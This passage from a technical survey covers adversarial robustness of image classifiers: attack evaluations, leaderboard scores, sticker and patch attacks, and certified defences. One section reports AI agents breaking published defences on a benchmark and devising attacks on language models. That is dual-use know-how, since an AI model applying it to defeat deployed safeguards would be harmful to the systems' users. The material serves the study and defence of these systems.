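K-winners-take-all, one of the thirteen defences Tramèr and colleagues studied, keeps only the largest values in each layer of the network and sets the rest to zero, which was meant to make gradients useless. Its paper reported 52.4% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. Of AutoAttack's four components, Square Attack did best, cutting accuracy to 20.4%, because it needs no gradients. FAB left accuracy at 79.3%, the same as on clean images. The other two, in the order of the earlier table, left 40.0% and 32.3%. Together the four components left 18.5%, so about 190 of the 10,000 test images survived Square Attack but fell to another component.

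### A defence that passed AutoAttack

Croce and Hein recommended AutoAttack as a minimum test, and a 2024 defence showed why it is only a minimum. The defence, "Ensemble everything everywhere", feeds a network several noisy copies of an image at different resolutions, makes a prediction from each of several layers and combines the predictions with a rule that discounts outliers. It needed no adversarial training and kept high accuracy on clean images. Its gradients also looked meaningful, because when an attack changed a blank image until the network classified it as a cat, cat-like features appeared, as they often do with robust models.

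Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, trained the defence with its official code. Under AutoAttack, its accuracy was 61.8% on CIFAR-10 and 47.9% on CIFAR-100, close to its designers' own results. When they adapted existing attack techniques to the defence's randomness and combination rule, accuracy fell to 10.9% and 13.6%. They used only 100 images for each dataset, but sampling error cannot explain the drop of about 50 points on CIFAR-10. They did not test the designers' strongest version, which added adversarial training, because its code and weights were not public.

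The team also tested the original attack, using a check that anyone could have run before publishing the defence. They retrained the network's last layer so that every image was certain to have an adversarial example nearby, then ran the attack on the retrained network. A sound attack should have succeeded every time, but this one succeeded in 60% of cases.

Re-tests can also have faults. An earlier version of Zhang and colleagues' report had wrong results because a bug allowed perturbations ten times larger than the budget. Stanislav Fort, one of the defence's designers, found the bug. For the corrected version, the team saved the altered images and measured them with a separate program.

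Some researchers think breaking a defence no longer takes new ideas, only the patience to apply known techniques until one works. If so, a machine might be able to break defences.

### AI agents as testers

Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) built *AutoAdvExBench* to measure how well AI agents can break published defences without help. They searched about 600,000 papers and found 211 distinct defences with public code. After a few hours' work on each, they got the code from only 46 papers to run, so most published defences are hard to re-test. The benchmark contains 51 implementations from these papers and 24 tidier ones from a self-study course. An agent receives a defence's code and 1,000 images, and breaks the defence if it cuts accuracy to less than half the clean level within the budget.

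| Agent | Real-world defences broken | Course exercises broken |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 13% | 75% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 21% | 54% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 30% | 79% |
| Best combination of agents | 37% | 87% |

The last two rows come from a later version of *AutoAdvExBench*, also from 2025. The exercises use ideas from real defences, so the gap between the columns is largely due to the state of the code. No agent in the first round broke any of the 16 defences written for an outdated version of TensorFlow, a machine-learning library, because the agents kept calling functions that version did not have.

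Obfuscated gradients also stopped AI agents. Claude 3.7 Sonnet got 31 of the 51 real defences running in a usable form and obtained gradients for 22, but a single gradient step worked on only 13. When the gradients existed but weren't useful for an attack, the agent never found the right remedy. Tramèr and colleagues thought this part of the job needed human judgement.

These scores are from 2025 and probably understate what agents can do now. *Claudini* (2026) reports that agents running their own research devised white-box attacks on language models that outperformed all 30-plus existing methods. Language models are a different target, but the result is some evidence that adaptive attacks can be automated. Breaking a benchmark entry does not prove that the original defence fails, because Carlini and colleagues simplified some implementations and may have used poor settings for others.

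### The current scores

RobustBench keeps a public leaderboard of more than 120 models, with AutoAttack as the standard test. It restricts entries to keep out designs that merely make gradient attacks fail. It also invites outsiders to submit adaptive attacks, especially where AutoAttack flags a possible overestimate of robustness, and aims to show the lowest robust accuracy anyone has found for each model. AutoAttack was still the standard tool in September 2026, according to *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026).

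Bunzel recorded the top models on the leaderboard in July 2026. On CIFAR-10, with a budget of 8/255, the top model had 93.6% clean and 75.28% robust accuracy. On ImageNet, with a budget of 4/255, the top model had 78.80% clean and 62.12% robust accuracy. Both models use MeanSparse, a method from 2024 that modifies a network after training. The newest model on the leaderboard also dates from 2024, so the top scores had not changed in about two years.

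The best model for CIFAR-10 still mislabels a quarter of the images under attack, although robustness has improved considerably since 2017. The scores below are comparable because they were all measured with AutoAttack.

| CIFAR-10 network | Year | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues | 2017 | 87.1% | 44.0% |
| Carmon and colleagues, with extra images | 2019 | 89.7% | 59.5% |
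| Rice and colleagues, with early stopping | 2020 | 85.3% | 53.4% |
| Bartoldson and colleagues | 2024 | 93.7% | 73.7% |
| MeanSparse | 2024 | 93.6% | 75.3% |

Extra training images account for much of the progress on CIFAR-10, whose training set is small. Researchers first added unlabelled photographs and later used image generators to make tens of millions of new pictures. On ImageNet, 29 of the 30 robust models that Bunzel lists used no additional data, so larger models, newer designs and better training methods must account for most of the progress there. In 2020 Croce and Hein measured 27.6% robust accuracy for an adversarially trained ImageNet network, less than half the current best.

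### What more computing power would buy

Bartoldson and colleagues tried to work out how far this progress could go. They trained networks with between 6 million and 316 million weights on up to 100 million generated images, and used generators of varying quality. They then fitted a formula for the loss under attack, which for perfect generated images is

$$L = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}} + E$$

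N is the number of weights, D is the number of training images, and the other letters are constants estimated from the training runs. A larger network reduces the first term, and more images reduce the second. Neither reduces E, the loss that would remain with unlimited weights and images. Worse images raise both B and E, so generating more images can't fully make up for a poor generator.

The formula implied that the previous record holder, a network with 267 million weights and 70.7% robust accuracy, was too large for the amount of data it was trained on. Bartoldson and colleagues used the same amount of computation to train a network with 79 million weights on more images, and it reached 71.6% robust accuracy.

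In their longer-range projection, robust accuracy levels off near 90% even with perfect images and unlimited computation. They estimated that matching human performance would take 10³⁰ operations, which would occupy about 25,000 of the leading chips of 2024 for some 3,000 years. The exact figure is unreliable because it extends a trend far beyond their largest training run, but their conclusion about scaling would hold even if the estimate were off by a large factor. Leaderboard scores since then give no reason to doubt that conclusion, but they are weak evidence because there have been no new entries.

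### How well people do on the same images

Bartoldson and colleagues suspected that the 90% ceiling might come from the test itself. AutoAttack had fooled their best network on 2,629 of the 10,000 test images. Three team members labelled these altered images and got about 64% right on average. Nobody checked the other 7,371, but if people labelled all of those correctly, their accuracy on the whole set would be 90.46%.

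The team judged 727 of the images to be invalid because the original label no longer fitted the picture. Some had become too unclear to identify. In 39% of the invalid images, most people chose the same wrong label as the network, because the attack had in effect drawn a different animal or vehicle. The invalid images are therefore not adversarial examples in the usual sense. Leaving out all 727 raises the network's robust accuracy from 73.7% to 79.5% and the estimate for people to 96.5%.

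Part of the remaining error on CIFAR-10 is therefore a fault in the benchmark, because a budget of 8/255 can change what some tiny pictures show, at least when the attack targets a robust network. A gap of 17 points remains after the correction, but the comparison favours the people in one respect, since the attack searched for images that fool the network, not a person. The human figures are also rough, because there were only three participants, all from the research team.

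The close match between the projected ceiling and the human score is also weaker support than it looks, because the ceiling is projected for an ideal future network, while the human score depends on which images fooled one particular network in 2024.

### Beyond small classifiers

Most of this evidence concerns classifiers with a fixed list of labels, whereas many current systems take in both images and text. *Double Visual Defense* showed with CLIP that adversarial training can be applied to the image encoders of such systems. But *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) concludes that no defence yet combines scalability, provable guarantees and practical robustness against the attacks that matter for deployed multimodal systems. It accepts that adversarial training has withstood adaptive attacks, but argues that the method scales poorly with model size. The leaderboard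 suggests that larger models gain robustness, so the difficulty is mainly the computation needed to train them.

The paper also objects that robustness to one kind of attack does not carry over to others. Every score in this section assumes small changes within a fixed budget, mostly 8/255 or 4/255 per pixel value. Athalye and colleagues had already noted in 2018 that training only on l-infinity examples gives limited protection against attacks bounded by a different norm.

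## Adversarial training against stickers, eyeglass frames and patches

A sticker on a road sign makes large changes to a few pixels, whereas PGD adversarial training normally prepares a network for small changes to all of them. In *Defending Against Physically Realizable Attacks on Image Classification*, Wu, Tong and Vorobeychik (2019) found that this training helps only a little against simulated stickers and eyeglass frames. They then kept the training method but changed the perturbation, covering part of each training image with an adversarial rectangle. Networks trained this way resisted the same attacks far better, though researchers later found patches and face masks that fool networks trained in this or a similar way.

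### Why a sticker is outside the budget

On a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels, an l-infinity budget of 8/255 allows a total l2 change of at most about 1.7. A sticker of 7 by 7 pixels covers less than 5% of the image, or 147 of its 3,072 values, but it can change each of them by the full range, about 32 times as much as the budget allows. The l2 norm of the change can therefore reach

$$\sqrt{147 \times 1^2} \approx 12.1$$

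This maximum assumes that every value under the sticker moves from one end of the range to the other. If the surface was mid-grey, no value can move by more than half the range, so the maximum falls to about 6, which is still more than three times the budget.

In the linear model with an average absolute weight of 0.01, a perturbation that used the whole budget of 8/255 lowered the score by 0.96. Changing only the 147 values under the sticker can lower it by 1.47, or by about 0.74 on a mid-grey surface. So a sticker covering a twentieth of the picture can lower the score roughly as much as a faint perturbation of the whole picture, and more if the weights under it are larger than average.

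Raising the training budget until it includes stickers does not work, because the attacker could then erase the whole image, and no classifier can withstand that. At an l-infinity budget of 128/255, an attacker could turn every image the same uniform grey, and a sticker may need twice that budget. An l2 budget of 12 has the same problem, because a picture whose values typically differ from mid-grey by 0.2 is only about 11 away from uniform grey. A useful budget for stickers therefore has to limit the area of the change instead of its l-infinity or l2 norm.

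### How PGD-trained networks did

Wu and colleagues used physically realizable attacks, which are changes that somebody could make to a real object, but they simulated them digitally and printed nothing. They pasted Sharif and colleagues' eyeglass frames into photos of faces, and the sticker shapes from Eykholt and colleagues' attack into pictures of stop signs, then optimised the colours inside those shapes. They counted any wrong label as a success and computed each perturbation with full access to the network under attack.

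The face network recognised ten people and labelled 98.9% of its test photos correctly. The team adversarially trained copies of it with budgets of 4 and 8 brightness levels, using either 7 or 50 PGD steps per image. At a budget of 16, training made no progress. Curriculum adversarial training, which starts with a budget of 4 and doubles it after each round, let them train at 16 and 32.

None of these networks did well once the eyeglass attack had run for more than 20 steps. The most robust ones, trained at a budget of 8, labelled fewer than 40% of faces correctly under strong attacks, and fewer than 70% without any attack. Using 50 PGD steps in training instead of 7 made almost no difference. The curriculum networks kept more of their clean accuracy but were much easier to fool.

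For road signs, the team used LISA-CNN and tested it on 40 stop signs. After 1,000 attack steps, the undefended network still labelled 25% of them correctly. Most of the PGD-trained versions were barely better, and the best, a curriculum network trained up to a budget of 16, reached 42.5%. That is 17 signs against 10, so even this gain is uncertain. At a budget of 32, training left a network that misread most stop signs with no attack at all. (Randomised smoothing, which takes a vote over many noisy copies of an image, did better on the stop signs, at 62.5%, but was nearly useless against the glasses.)

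The networks may have done so poorly because they had failed to learn from the l-infinity examples at all, or because they had learned to resist the wrong kind of perturbation. To find out which, Wu and colleagues attacked the same kinds of network with ordinary PGD.

| Task | Training | No attack | l-infinity attack, 8/255 | Sticker or patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Road signs | Ordinary | 98.7% | 24.7% | 25% |
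| Road signs | PGD curriculum, up to 16/255 | 97.0% | 86.8% | 42.5% |
| Faces | Ordinary | 98.9% | 0% | 80.7% |
| Faces | PGD curriculum, up to 16/255 | 90.6% | 73.6% | 48.3% |

*The last column is for stickers on the 40 stop signs, and for a patch over 5% of each face. The other columns cover all kinds of sign.*

On road signs, the l-infinity and sticker attacks did about the same damage to the undefended network. PGD training recovered 62 percentage points against the l-infinity attack but only 17.5 against the stickers, so most of the protection did not carry over. The comparison is imperfect because the l-infinity test covered every kind of sign and the sticker test covered only stop signs. For faces, the control covered only the curriculum networks, not the plain ones that had done best against the glasses.

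On faces, every PGD-trained network did worse than the undefended one against a patch covering 5% of the picture, with accuracies between 21.8% and 57.4%, compared with 80.7%. Lower clean accuracy cannot fully explain this, since one of these networks classified 97.9% of faces correctly without a patch but only 52.5% with one. Against patches covering 20% or more, the undefended network did worst. On road signs, the best PGD-trained network did better than the undefended one even against small patches, with 86.9% accuracy compared with 75.9%. So PGD training can either help or hurt against a patch, depending on the task and the patch's size.

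### When resisting one perturbation means yielding to another

*Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* (Tramèr and Boneh, 2019) offers a reason why adversarial training might hurt. It compares an l-infinity attack with an l1 attack on Tsipras and colleagues' problem, which has one strong feature and many weak ones. The l1 norm is the sum of the sizes of all the changes, so an l1 attacker can put the entire allowed change into one feature.

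With the same numbers as before, a classifier that uses only the strong feature resists an l-infinity attack of 0.06. But an l1 budget of 2 is just enough to flip that feature between +1 and −1, which makes the classifier always wrong. The l-infinity attack defeats a classifier that adds up the 10,000 weak features. But their sum is typically 300 in the direction of the label, and an l1 budget of 2 moves it by only 2, so this classifier stays more than 99% accurate under the l1 attack.

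Using both kinds of feature does not avoid this. Tramèr and Boneh prove that, on this problem, every classifier's error rate averaged over the two attacks is at least 50%, the error rate of a classifier that gives every input the same label. They prove a similar result for l-infinity attacks and small rotations or shifts of the image.

A patch is a concentrated change like the l1 attack, so PGD training that pushes a network towards a few strong features might well make it easier to fool with a patch. Wu and colleagues' results for small patches on faces fit this explanation, but their results for road signs do not. Real images are much messier than the constructed problem, and Tramèr and Boneh caution against overinterpreting it.

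The obvious response is to train on several kinds of perturbation at once. Tramèr and Boneh tried two versions, one that trained on every kind for each image and one that trained only on the kind that raised the loss most. On CIFAR-10 and MNIST, the networks' error rates under each attack were usually 5 to 10 percentage points higher than those of a network trained against that attack alone.

The results on MNIST were worse. A network trained on l1, l2 and l-infinity attacks together appeared to resist all of them, but attacks that did not use gradients cut its accuracy to 52%. Training had made the network's gradients useless to the l1 and l2 attacks. This is evidence against the idea that training with a strong multi-step attack is enough to prevent obfuscated gradients. The idea seems to hold for PGD on colour photographs within a single l-infinity budget, but that does not mean it will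 hold for every perturbation used in training.

### Training on adversarial rectangles

Stickers, glasses and patches all cover part of the image with something else. Wu and colleagues therefore trained on what they call rectangular occlusion attacks. The attacker may place one rectangle of fixed size anywhere in the image and fill it with an adversarial pattern. For each training image, a program carries out these steps:

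1. It slides a plain grey rectangle across the picture and records the loss at each position.
2. It fixes the rectangle where the loss was highest.
3. It runs PGD on the pixels inside, with a budget of half the full brightness range.
4. It updates the network's weights on the result, as in ordinary adversarial training.

Finding the position with a grey rectangle saves a lot of computation. The program tries every second pixel, so a 32 by 32 image has up to 256 positions, and running 30 PGD steps at each would take 7,680 gradient calculations. With the grey rectangle, it takes 256 evaluations of the loss and 30 gradient calculations. A faster version first uses the gradient to pick ten promising positions and tries only those. However, this search finds the position where covering the image with grey raises the loss most, and an adversarial pattern might do more damage somewhere else.

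For road signs, the rectangles covered about 5% of the image. The table shows accuracy on the 40 stop signs as the sticker attack runs longer.

| Training | All signs, no attack | 10 attack steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 98.7% | 42.5% | 32.5% | 25% |
| PGD curriculum, up to 16/255 | 97.0% | 57.5% | 45% | 42.5% |
| Rectangles, full search | 92.5% | 92% | 92% | 90.5% |
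| Rectangles, faster search | 95.8% | 85% | 85.5% | 84% |

Wu and colleagues report robust accuracy above 90% and clean accuracy of about 95%, but for different networks. The network with more than 90% accuracy under attack classified 92.5% of unaltered signs correctly, making about six times as many errors on them as an ordinary network.

The 90.5% is also the best result from 16 trained versions, which covered two rectangle shapes, two search methods and four numbers of PGD steps. After 1,000 attack steps, their accuracies ranged from 71% to 90.5% and averaged about 82%. Using more PGD steps in training did not reliably improve accuracy. Choosing the best version by its score on the same 40 signs somewhat inflates that score. But even the worst of the 16 was far more accurate than the best PGD-trained network, so selection does not explain the improvement.

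For faces, the training rectangles covered about 10% of the picture. Networks trained with them resisted the eyeglass frames much better than PGD-trained networks did, even though the frames are not rectangular. These networks also resisted other shapes, such as triangles and a heart. Changing the rectangle's proportions made little difference against the glasses. The results for patches depended more on size.

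| Training, faces | 5% patch | 10% | 15% | 20% | 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 80.7% | 41.2% | 19.4% | 9.8% | 5.8% |
| PGD curriculum, up to 16/255 | 48.3% | 34.4% | 28.9% | 23.5% | 19.0% |
| Oblong rectangles | 98.7% | 97.8% | 97.2% | 81.2% | 24.2% |
| Square rectangles | 98.4% | 97.3% | 96.5% | 63.2% | 44.1% |

The protection extended somewhat beyond the area used in training, then dropped steeply. It did not extend to faint changes to the whole image. Under an l-infinity attack of 8/255, the rectangle-trained face networks scored 0%, the same as the undefended network. The sign networks scored between 39% and 47%, compared with 86.8% for the PGD curriculum network. Protecting against both kinds of attack would require training on both, with the trade-offs that Tramèr and Boneh measured.

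### How hard the attacks tried

Wu and colleagues recomputed the sticker and eyeglass attacks against each new network, so the attacks were adaptive in a basic sense. They also ran the sticker attack for up to 1,000 steps, and the results hardly changed after the first 10. But the stickers always stayed in the positions from the original attack. An attacker who knew about the rectangles might look for an arrangement that the training covered badly. All the attacks also relied on gradients, so they could not show whether the new training had made the gradients less useful.

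The patch test was easier still, because it used one patch, made from 27 photos, for many different faces and pasted it at random positions. Rao, Stutz and Schiele (2020) point out in *Adversarial Training against Location-Optimized Adversarial Patches* that a patch tailored to each image is a stronger attack. Their attack optimizes the patch's pattern and position together, moving the patch two pixels after each step if that raises the loss.

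Rao and colleagues trained small networks on German road signs and on CIFAR-10, with patches covering 6.25% of the image. Half of the images in each training batch were clean. They attacked each network with the moving patch and took the worst result for each image over 33 attempts of up to 1,000 steps.

| Patches used in training | Signs, clean | Signs, attacked | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, attacked |
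|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.3% | 1.2% | 90.3% | 0.0% |
| Random noise | 98.0% | 20.1% | 90.9% | 0.1% |
| Adversarial, fixed position | 97.9% | 6.1% | 89.9% | 14.9% |
| Adversarial, random position | 97.9% | 83.6% | 90.9% | 36.7% |
| Adversarial, moves if one random direction helps | 97.6% | 89.6% | 91.3% | 37.2% |
| Adversarial, moves in the best of four directions | 97.3% | 89.4% | 91.2% | 54.9% |

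A network trained on patches in one corner gained almost no robustness to patches elsewhere. On road signs, it did even worse than a network trained on random noise in varying places. Most of the gain on signs came from varying the position, and letting the patch move added another six points.

On CIFAR-10, moving the patch was less clearly the best use of the computation. Trying four directions requires four extra passes through the network at every step. When Rao and colleagues spent the same computation on 50 PGD steps at a random position, accuracy under the moving patch was 64.3%, higher than for any network in the table. On road signs, this longer training at random positions gave only 80.0%, so moving the patch was worth the extra computation there.

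None of Rao and colleagues' networks lost appreciable clean accuracy, whereas Wu and colleagues' sign classifiers did. Rao and colleagues suggest that an image with a patch on it is so unlike a clean one that learning to classify it does not interfere with classifying clean images. They also kept every patch out of the middle of the image, after finding that accuracy dropped significantly when patches could cover the object. Wu and colleagues' rectangles could go anywhere, which probably explains part of the difference.

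The CIFAR-10 network trained with random patch positions kept 81.9% accuracy against a randomly placed patch optimised for 100 steps, but only 42.8% when the patch was optimised for 1,000 steps. Wu and colleagues used 100 steps per image to design their patches, so their patch results are probably too favourable, even if their sticker results are not.

### Smaller patches and bigger masks

Cosgrove, Kortylewski and colleagues (2020) soon got much worse results with the same kind of training. In *Robustness Out of the Box*, they used Rao and colleagues' code to train a larger network on German road signs, placing the patches at random positions. They tested it with two attacks that use only the model's outputs and choose both the pattern and the position of the patch. With patches covering just 1% of the image, the attacks succeeded on 79.9% and 79.4% of the signs that the network had classified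 correctly. Without adversarial training, the rates were 90.1% and 92.6%.

Random positions in training cannot fully explain the gap, since Rao and colleagues' random-position network kept 83.6% accuracy. The new test used different attacks and a different network, which worked on images enlarged to 224 by 224 pixels. Rao and colleagues also kept patches out of the middle of the sign in both training and testing, whereas the new attacks optimised the position. A patch near the number on a speed limit sign may do more harm than one at the edge.

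On photographs of objects such as cars and aeroplanes, the training cut the success rate of one attack from 91.6% to 34.2% when it used a single patch covering 10% of the image. The rate was 79.5% when the attack divided the same area among four patches, because the network had learned to deal with only one patch at a time.

Cosgrove and colleagues preferred a network that models each class as an arrangement of parts and ignores any region that fits none of them. Without adversarial training, it limited the same two versions of the attack to success rates of 7.8% and 24.9%. However, it was poor at telling speed limits apart and classified only 61.7% of unaltered road signs correctly. Fine-tuning raised this to 75.9%, but also raised the single-patch attack's success rate on signs from 23.7% to 40.6%. They restored clean accuracy to the usual level by running an ordinary network first and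 using the parts-based one only when the ordinary network's confidence was low.

Networks trained with rectangles were still vulnerable to larger coverings. In *FACESEC*, Tong, Chen and colleagues (2021) retrained five face-recognition networks with Wu and colleagues' method. Tong and Vorobeychik worked on both studies. The team simulated eyeglass frames, stickers on the cheeks and forehead, and face masks. The masks had a coarse grid of colours because cloth cannot carry a fine pattern. They caused errors on more than 70% of faces for four of the five networks.

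A mask hides much of the face whatever its colours, so some of these errors might have occurred without the adversarial pattern. The pattern probably caused most of them, however. When Tong and colleagues designed masks without knowing a network's design or training data, the masks fooled the undefended networks only 26% to 30% of the time, and simply covering the mouth and nose should fool them no more often than that.

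The pattern of failures also varied between networks. VGGFace, the design that Wu and colleagues had used, kept more than 70% accuracy against glasses and stickers but was very vulnerable to masks. On FaceNet, by contrast, the training cut the success rate of masks from 100% to 24% but worked considerably less well against glasses and stickers. The test used only one photo of each of 100 people, so small differences mean little, but these differences are large. A good result for one network and accessory therefore does not reliably predict the result for another combination, even within face recognition.

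### Simulated stickers and printed ones

All these tests of patch training used digital images. Wu and colleagues argue that this makes their results a lower bound on real robustness, because a simulated sticker does not have to work after printing or from several angles. An example from Pavlitska and colleagues supports this. One of their ordinarily trained networks, CNN-STN, classified both of their altered American stop signs as a 45 mph limit when given the image files, with a confidence of 88.6% for one and nearly 100% for the other. It never gave that label when they printed the signs and filmed them.

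Some attacks still work after printing. A classifier of the same design, trained on German signs, was 99% confident in the wrong label for the digital image with the visible perturbation, and gave the printed version that label every time. The lower bound also holds only for the attack that Wu and colleagues simulated. An attacker can choose other shapes and sizes, and the mask results suggest that this choice matters more than the losses in printing. Blur and poor light in the camera image can also cause errors beyond those from the sticker.

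The benefit of rectangle training may also depend on the network. Wu and colleagues tested LISA-CNN on American signs, the combination that was easiest to fool in Pavlitska and colleagues' print test. In the latter study, two general-purpose networks, MobileNetV2 and ShuffleNetV2, resisted both digital attacks on American stop signs without adversarial training. Rectangle training might add much less to a network like that than the 65 points it added to LISA-CNN. Pavlitska and colleagues printed signs only for ordinarily trained classifiers, so a direct comparison would require repeating their wall test with networks trained on PGD examples and networks trained on rectangles.

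### Perturbations nobody trained on

A defender cannot train on every shape an attacker might use, so it matters how much adversarial training helps against changes it did not include. *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues, 2019; greatly expanded in 2023) introduces a benchmark to measure this. It uses eight attacks on ImageNet photographs, including adversarial snow, wood grain, pixelation, warping and overlaid polygons of random colours. Each attack has a few adjustable quantities, such as the brightness of every snowflake, and PGD searches for the values that raise the loss most. Defenders may not train on any of the eight.

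The polygons are the closest of these to a sticker, so the table lists them separately.

| Network | Adversarial training | Clean | l-infinity attack, 4/255 | Average of the eight | Polygons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | None | 76.1% | 0.0% | 1.6% | 0.0% |
| ResNet-50 | l-infinity, 8/255 | 54.5% | 38.9% | 10.0% | 0.7% |
| ResNet-50 | l2, budget of 5 | 56.1% | 34.1% | 13.9% | 0.3% |
| ConvNeXt-base | l-infinity, 4/255 | 76.1% | 58.0% | 22.3% | 2.5% |
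| ViT-base | l-infinity, 4/255 | 76.8% | 57.1% | 25.8% | 8.1% |
| DINOv2 ViT-large | None | 86.1% | 15.3% | 27.7% | 46.2% |

Adversarial training helped ResNet-50 against some attacks it had not been trained on. Its accuracy rose from 6.3% to 23.9% under wood grain and from 0.1% to 15.6% under snow. Its accuracy against the polygons rose by less than one point, which is about what one would expect from the budget comparison. The l2-trained version did better on average, largely because it resisted an attack that works through JPEG compression, but it was no better against polygons.

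Increasing the l-infinity training budget can even make a network less robust to other attacks. In the first version of the paper, Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) trained networks on 100 ImageNet classes with budgets from 1 to 32 brightness steps. They scored each network against each attack relative to networks trained on that attack, with 100 meaning equally good. As the training budget rose from 4 to 32, the score against l-infinity attacks rose from 72.1 to 88.1. The average score against six other attacks fell from 42.3 to 31.8, though this was still well above the 14.0 of an ordinary network. A developer who chose the budget using the usual l-infinity test would therefore have picked a network that did worse against nearly all the other attacks.

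DINOv2, a large transformer trained on a very large collection of images without adversarial training, had the best average in the table. It did far better than any other network against the polygons, though it still misclassified more than half of those images. Its score of 15.3% under the l-infinity attack would put it well below the adversarially trained networks on an ordinary robustness test. DINOv2 is also much larger than the ResNet-50, so the comparison does not separate the effect of size from that of training data. Kaufmann and colleagues found that robustness to unforeseen attacks had at least partly improved along with ordinary image recognition, while robustness to l-infinity attacks had not.

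## Defences with a proof against patches

A certified defence comes with a proof that, for a given image, no patch up to a stated size can change the prediction, wherever the attacker puts it and whatever it looks like. Robust accuracy, by contrast, is measured only against attacks that somebody has tried. Trying every patch is impossible, since a 32 by 32 pixel patch has 37,249 possible positions in a 224 by 224 image, and each of its 3,072 values can take 256 levels.

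Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the defended model labels correctly and for which the proof succeeds. If it is 60%, no attack within the stated limits can reduce accuracy below 60%, even if the attacker knows everything about the defence. The true worst-case accuracy may be higher, because an image without a certificate may still be safe, but it cannot exceed the robust accuracy measured with the best known attack.

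Chiang, Ni and colleagues found that simple white-box attacks broke most earlier defences against patches, and developed the first certified one (*Certified Defenses for Adversarial Patches*, 2020). Their method calculates the range of values each unit in the network could take under any allowed patch. Training this way takes so much computation that the method works only for small networks and small images. Most later methods instead take a vote among predictions made from different parts of the image.

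### Votes over noisy copies

The best-known voting method, randomised smoothing, was designed for small changes to the whole image. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, add random noise to many copies of an image, classify each copy and return the most common label. A perturbation that is small compared with the noise can shift the vote only a little. If the winning label gets a share p of the votes, with p above one half, no perturbation with an l2 norm below

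$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

can change the winner. Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise, and Φ⁻¹ converts the share into a number of standard deviations, so that 0.5 becomes 0 and 0.84 becomes about 1. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.84, the guarantee covers an l2 norm of about 0.5. A program has to estimate p from a sample of noisy copies, so the guarantee holds with high probability instead of certainty.

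Cohen and colleagues certified 49% of ImageNet images against changes with an l2 norm of up to 0.5, and *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers* (2019) raised this to 56%. But a norm of 0.5 only allows an attacker to change one pixel value by half its range, or all 150,528 values by a third of a brightness step each. A sticker of 32 by 32 pixels can reach a norm of 55, or 28 if the surface under it was mid-grey.

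Adding more noise extends the guarantee, but Goli and Farnia (2024) point out in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Partition-based Randomized Smoothing* that it also makes the image harder to see. If a program classifies 100,000 noisy copies and gives them all the same label, then at 99.9% confidence p is at least 0.99993 and the guarantee extends to 3.8σ. To cover a norm of 28, σ would have to be about 7, which is seven times the range from black to white, and the noise would hide the picture completely. No proof therefore supported randomised smoothing's partial success against Wu and colleagues' stickers.

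### Votes that see only part of the image

*(De)Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Defense against Patch Attacks* (2020) takes advantage of a patch's small area by showing the classifier one small part of the image at a time. Each part produces one vote, and a patch can affect only the votes from parts it overlaps.

Suppose each vote is based on a vertical strip 19 pixels wide, with one strip starting at each of the image's 224 columns and wrapping around at the edge. A patch 32 pixels wide overlaps at most 32 + 19 − 1 = 50 strips. Switching a vote from the winner to the runner-up narrows the lead by two, so the patch can erase a lead of at most 100 votes.

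| Votes for "stop" | Votes for "speed limit" | Lead | After 50 votes switch | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 160 | 40 | 120 | 110 to 90 | yes |
| 145 | 55 | 90 | 95 to 105 | no |

*The other 24 votes go to other labels.*

If a patch can touch at most k votes, it cannot overturn a lead of more than 2k. The argument assumes that the attacker controls every vote the patch touches, so it holds however the patch works. The guarantee is certain because the method uses no random sampling. A patch 64 pixels wide would touch 82 strips, so the image would need a lead of more than 164 votes for the guarantee to apply.

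The drawback is that a narrow strip often shows too little to identify anything. On CIFAR-10, the method had about 84% clean accuracy and certified about 58% of images against a 5-by-5-pixel patch. On ImageNet, its clean accuracy was only 44.4%, and it certified only 14.0% of images against a patch covering 2% of the image.

*PatchGuard* (2020) limits a patch's influence in a similar way, but inside the network. Each internal feature depends on only a small region of the image, so a single pass produces all the local evidence. The defence then removes the evidence from a region where it is suspiciously strong. An attacker who avoids this by keeping the patch's evidence weak has little effect on the result. However, *Certified Patch Robustness via Smoothed Vision Transformers* (2021) notes that PatchGuard gives no robustness against patches even slightly larger than the size it was set up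 for.

### Masking the image twice

*PatchCleanser* (Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2021) takes the opposite approach of covering the patch and running an ordinary classifier on nearly all the rest of the image. Because the patch's location is unknown, the defence tries a grid of masks. For a patch of 32 by 32 pixels on an ImageNet picture, it uses 36 masks of 64 by 64 pixels, which overlap enough that at least one hides the patch completely.

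A majority vote over the 36 masked images would not be safe, because the patch might be visible in 35 of them. PatchCleanser therefore masks twice:

1. It classifies the image under each mask. If all 36 predictions agree, it returns that label.
2. If they disagree, it takes each mask that gave a minority prediction and adds every mask in turn as a second one. If all these predictions match the minority prediction, it returns that label.
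3. If no minority prediction passes this test, it returns the majority label.

A clean test image gets a certificate if the classifier labels it correctly under each mask alone and under every pair of masks, a total of 666 combinations.

To see why this is enough, suppose an attacker adds a patch to such an image. One mask hides the patch, leaving the same image as if that mask were applied to the clean original. The classifier therefore labels it correctly, with or without a second mask, so the 36 predictions cannot all agree on a wrong label. A wrong minority prediction cannot pass step 2, because one of the second masks hides the patch and restores the correct label. If the correct label is in the minority, it passes step 2, and if it is in the majority, step 3 returns it.

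Minority Reports, an earlier defence, uses one round of masking and raises an alarm when the predictions disagree. Its guarantee is weaker because an attacker can keep the alarm on permanently and stop the system from classifying anything.

### Accuracy and computing cost on ImageNet

With a large transformer, PatchCleanser had 83.9% clean accuracy on ImageNet, less than a percentage point below the undefended network. It certified 66.4% of images against a patch covering 1% of the picture, 62.1% at 2% and 59.0% at 3%. But it took 0.67 seconds per image on one graphics processor.

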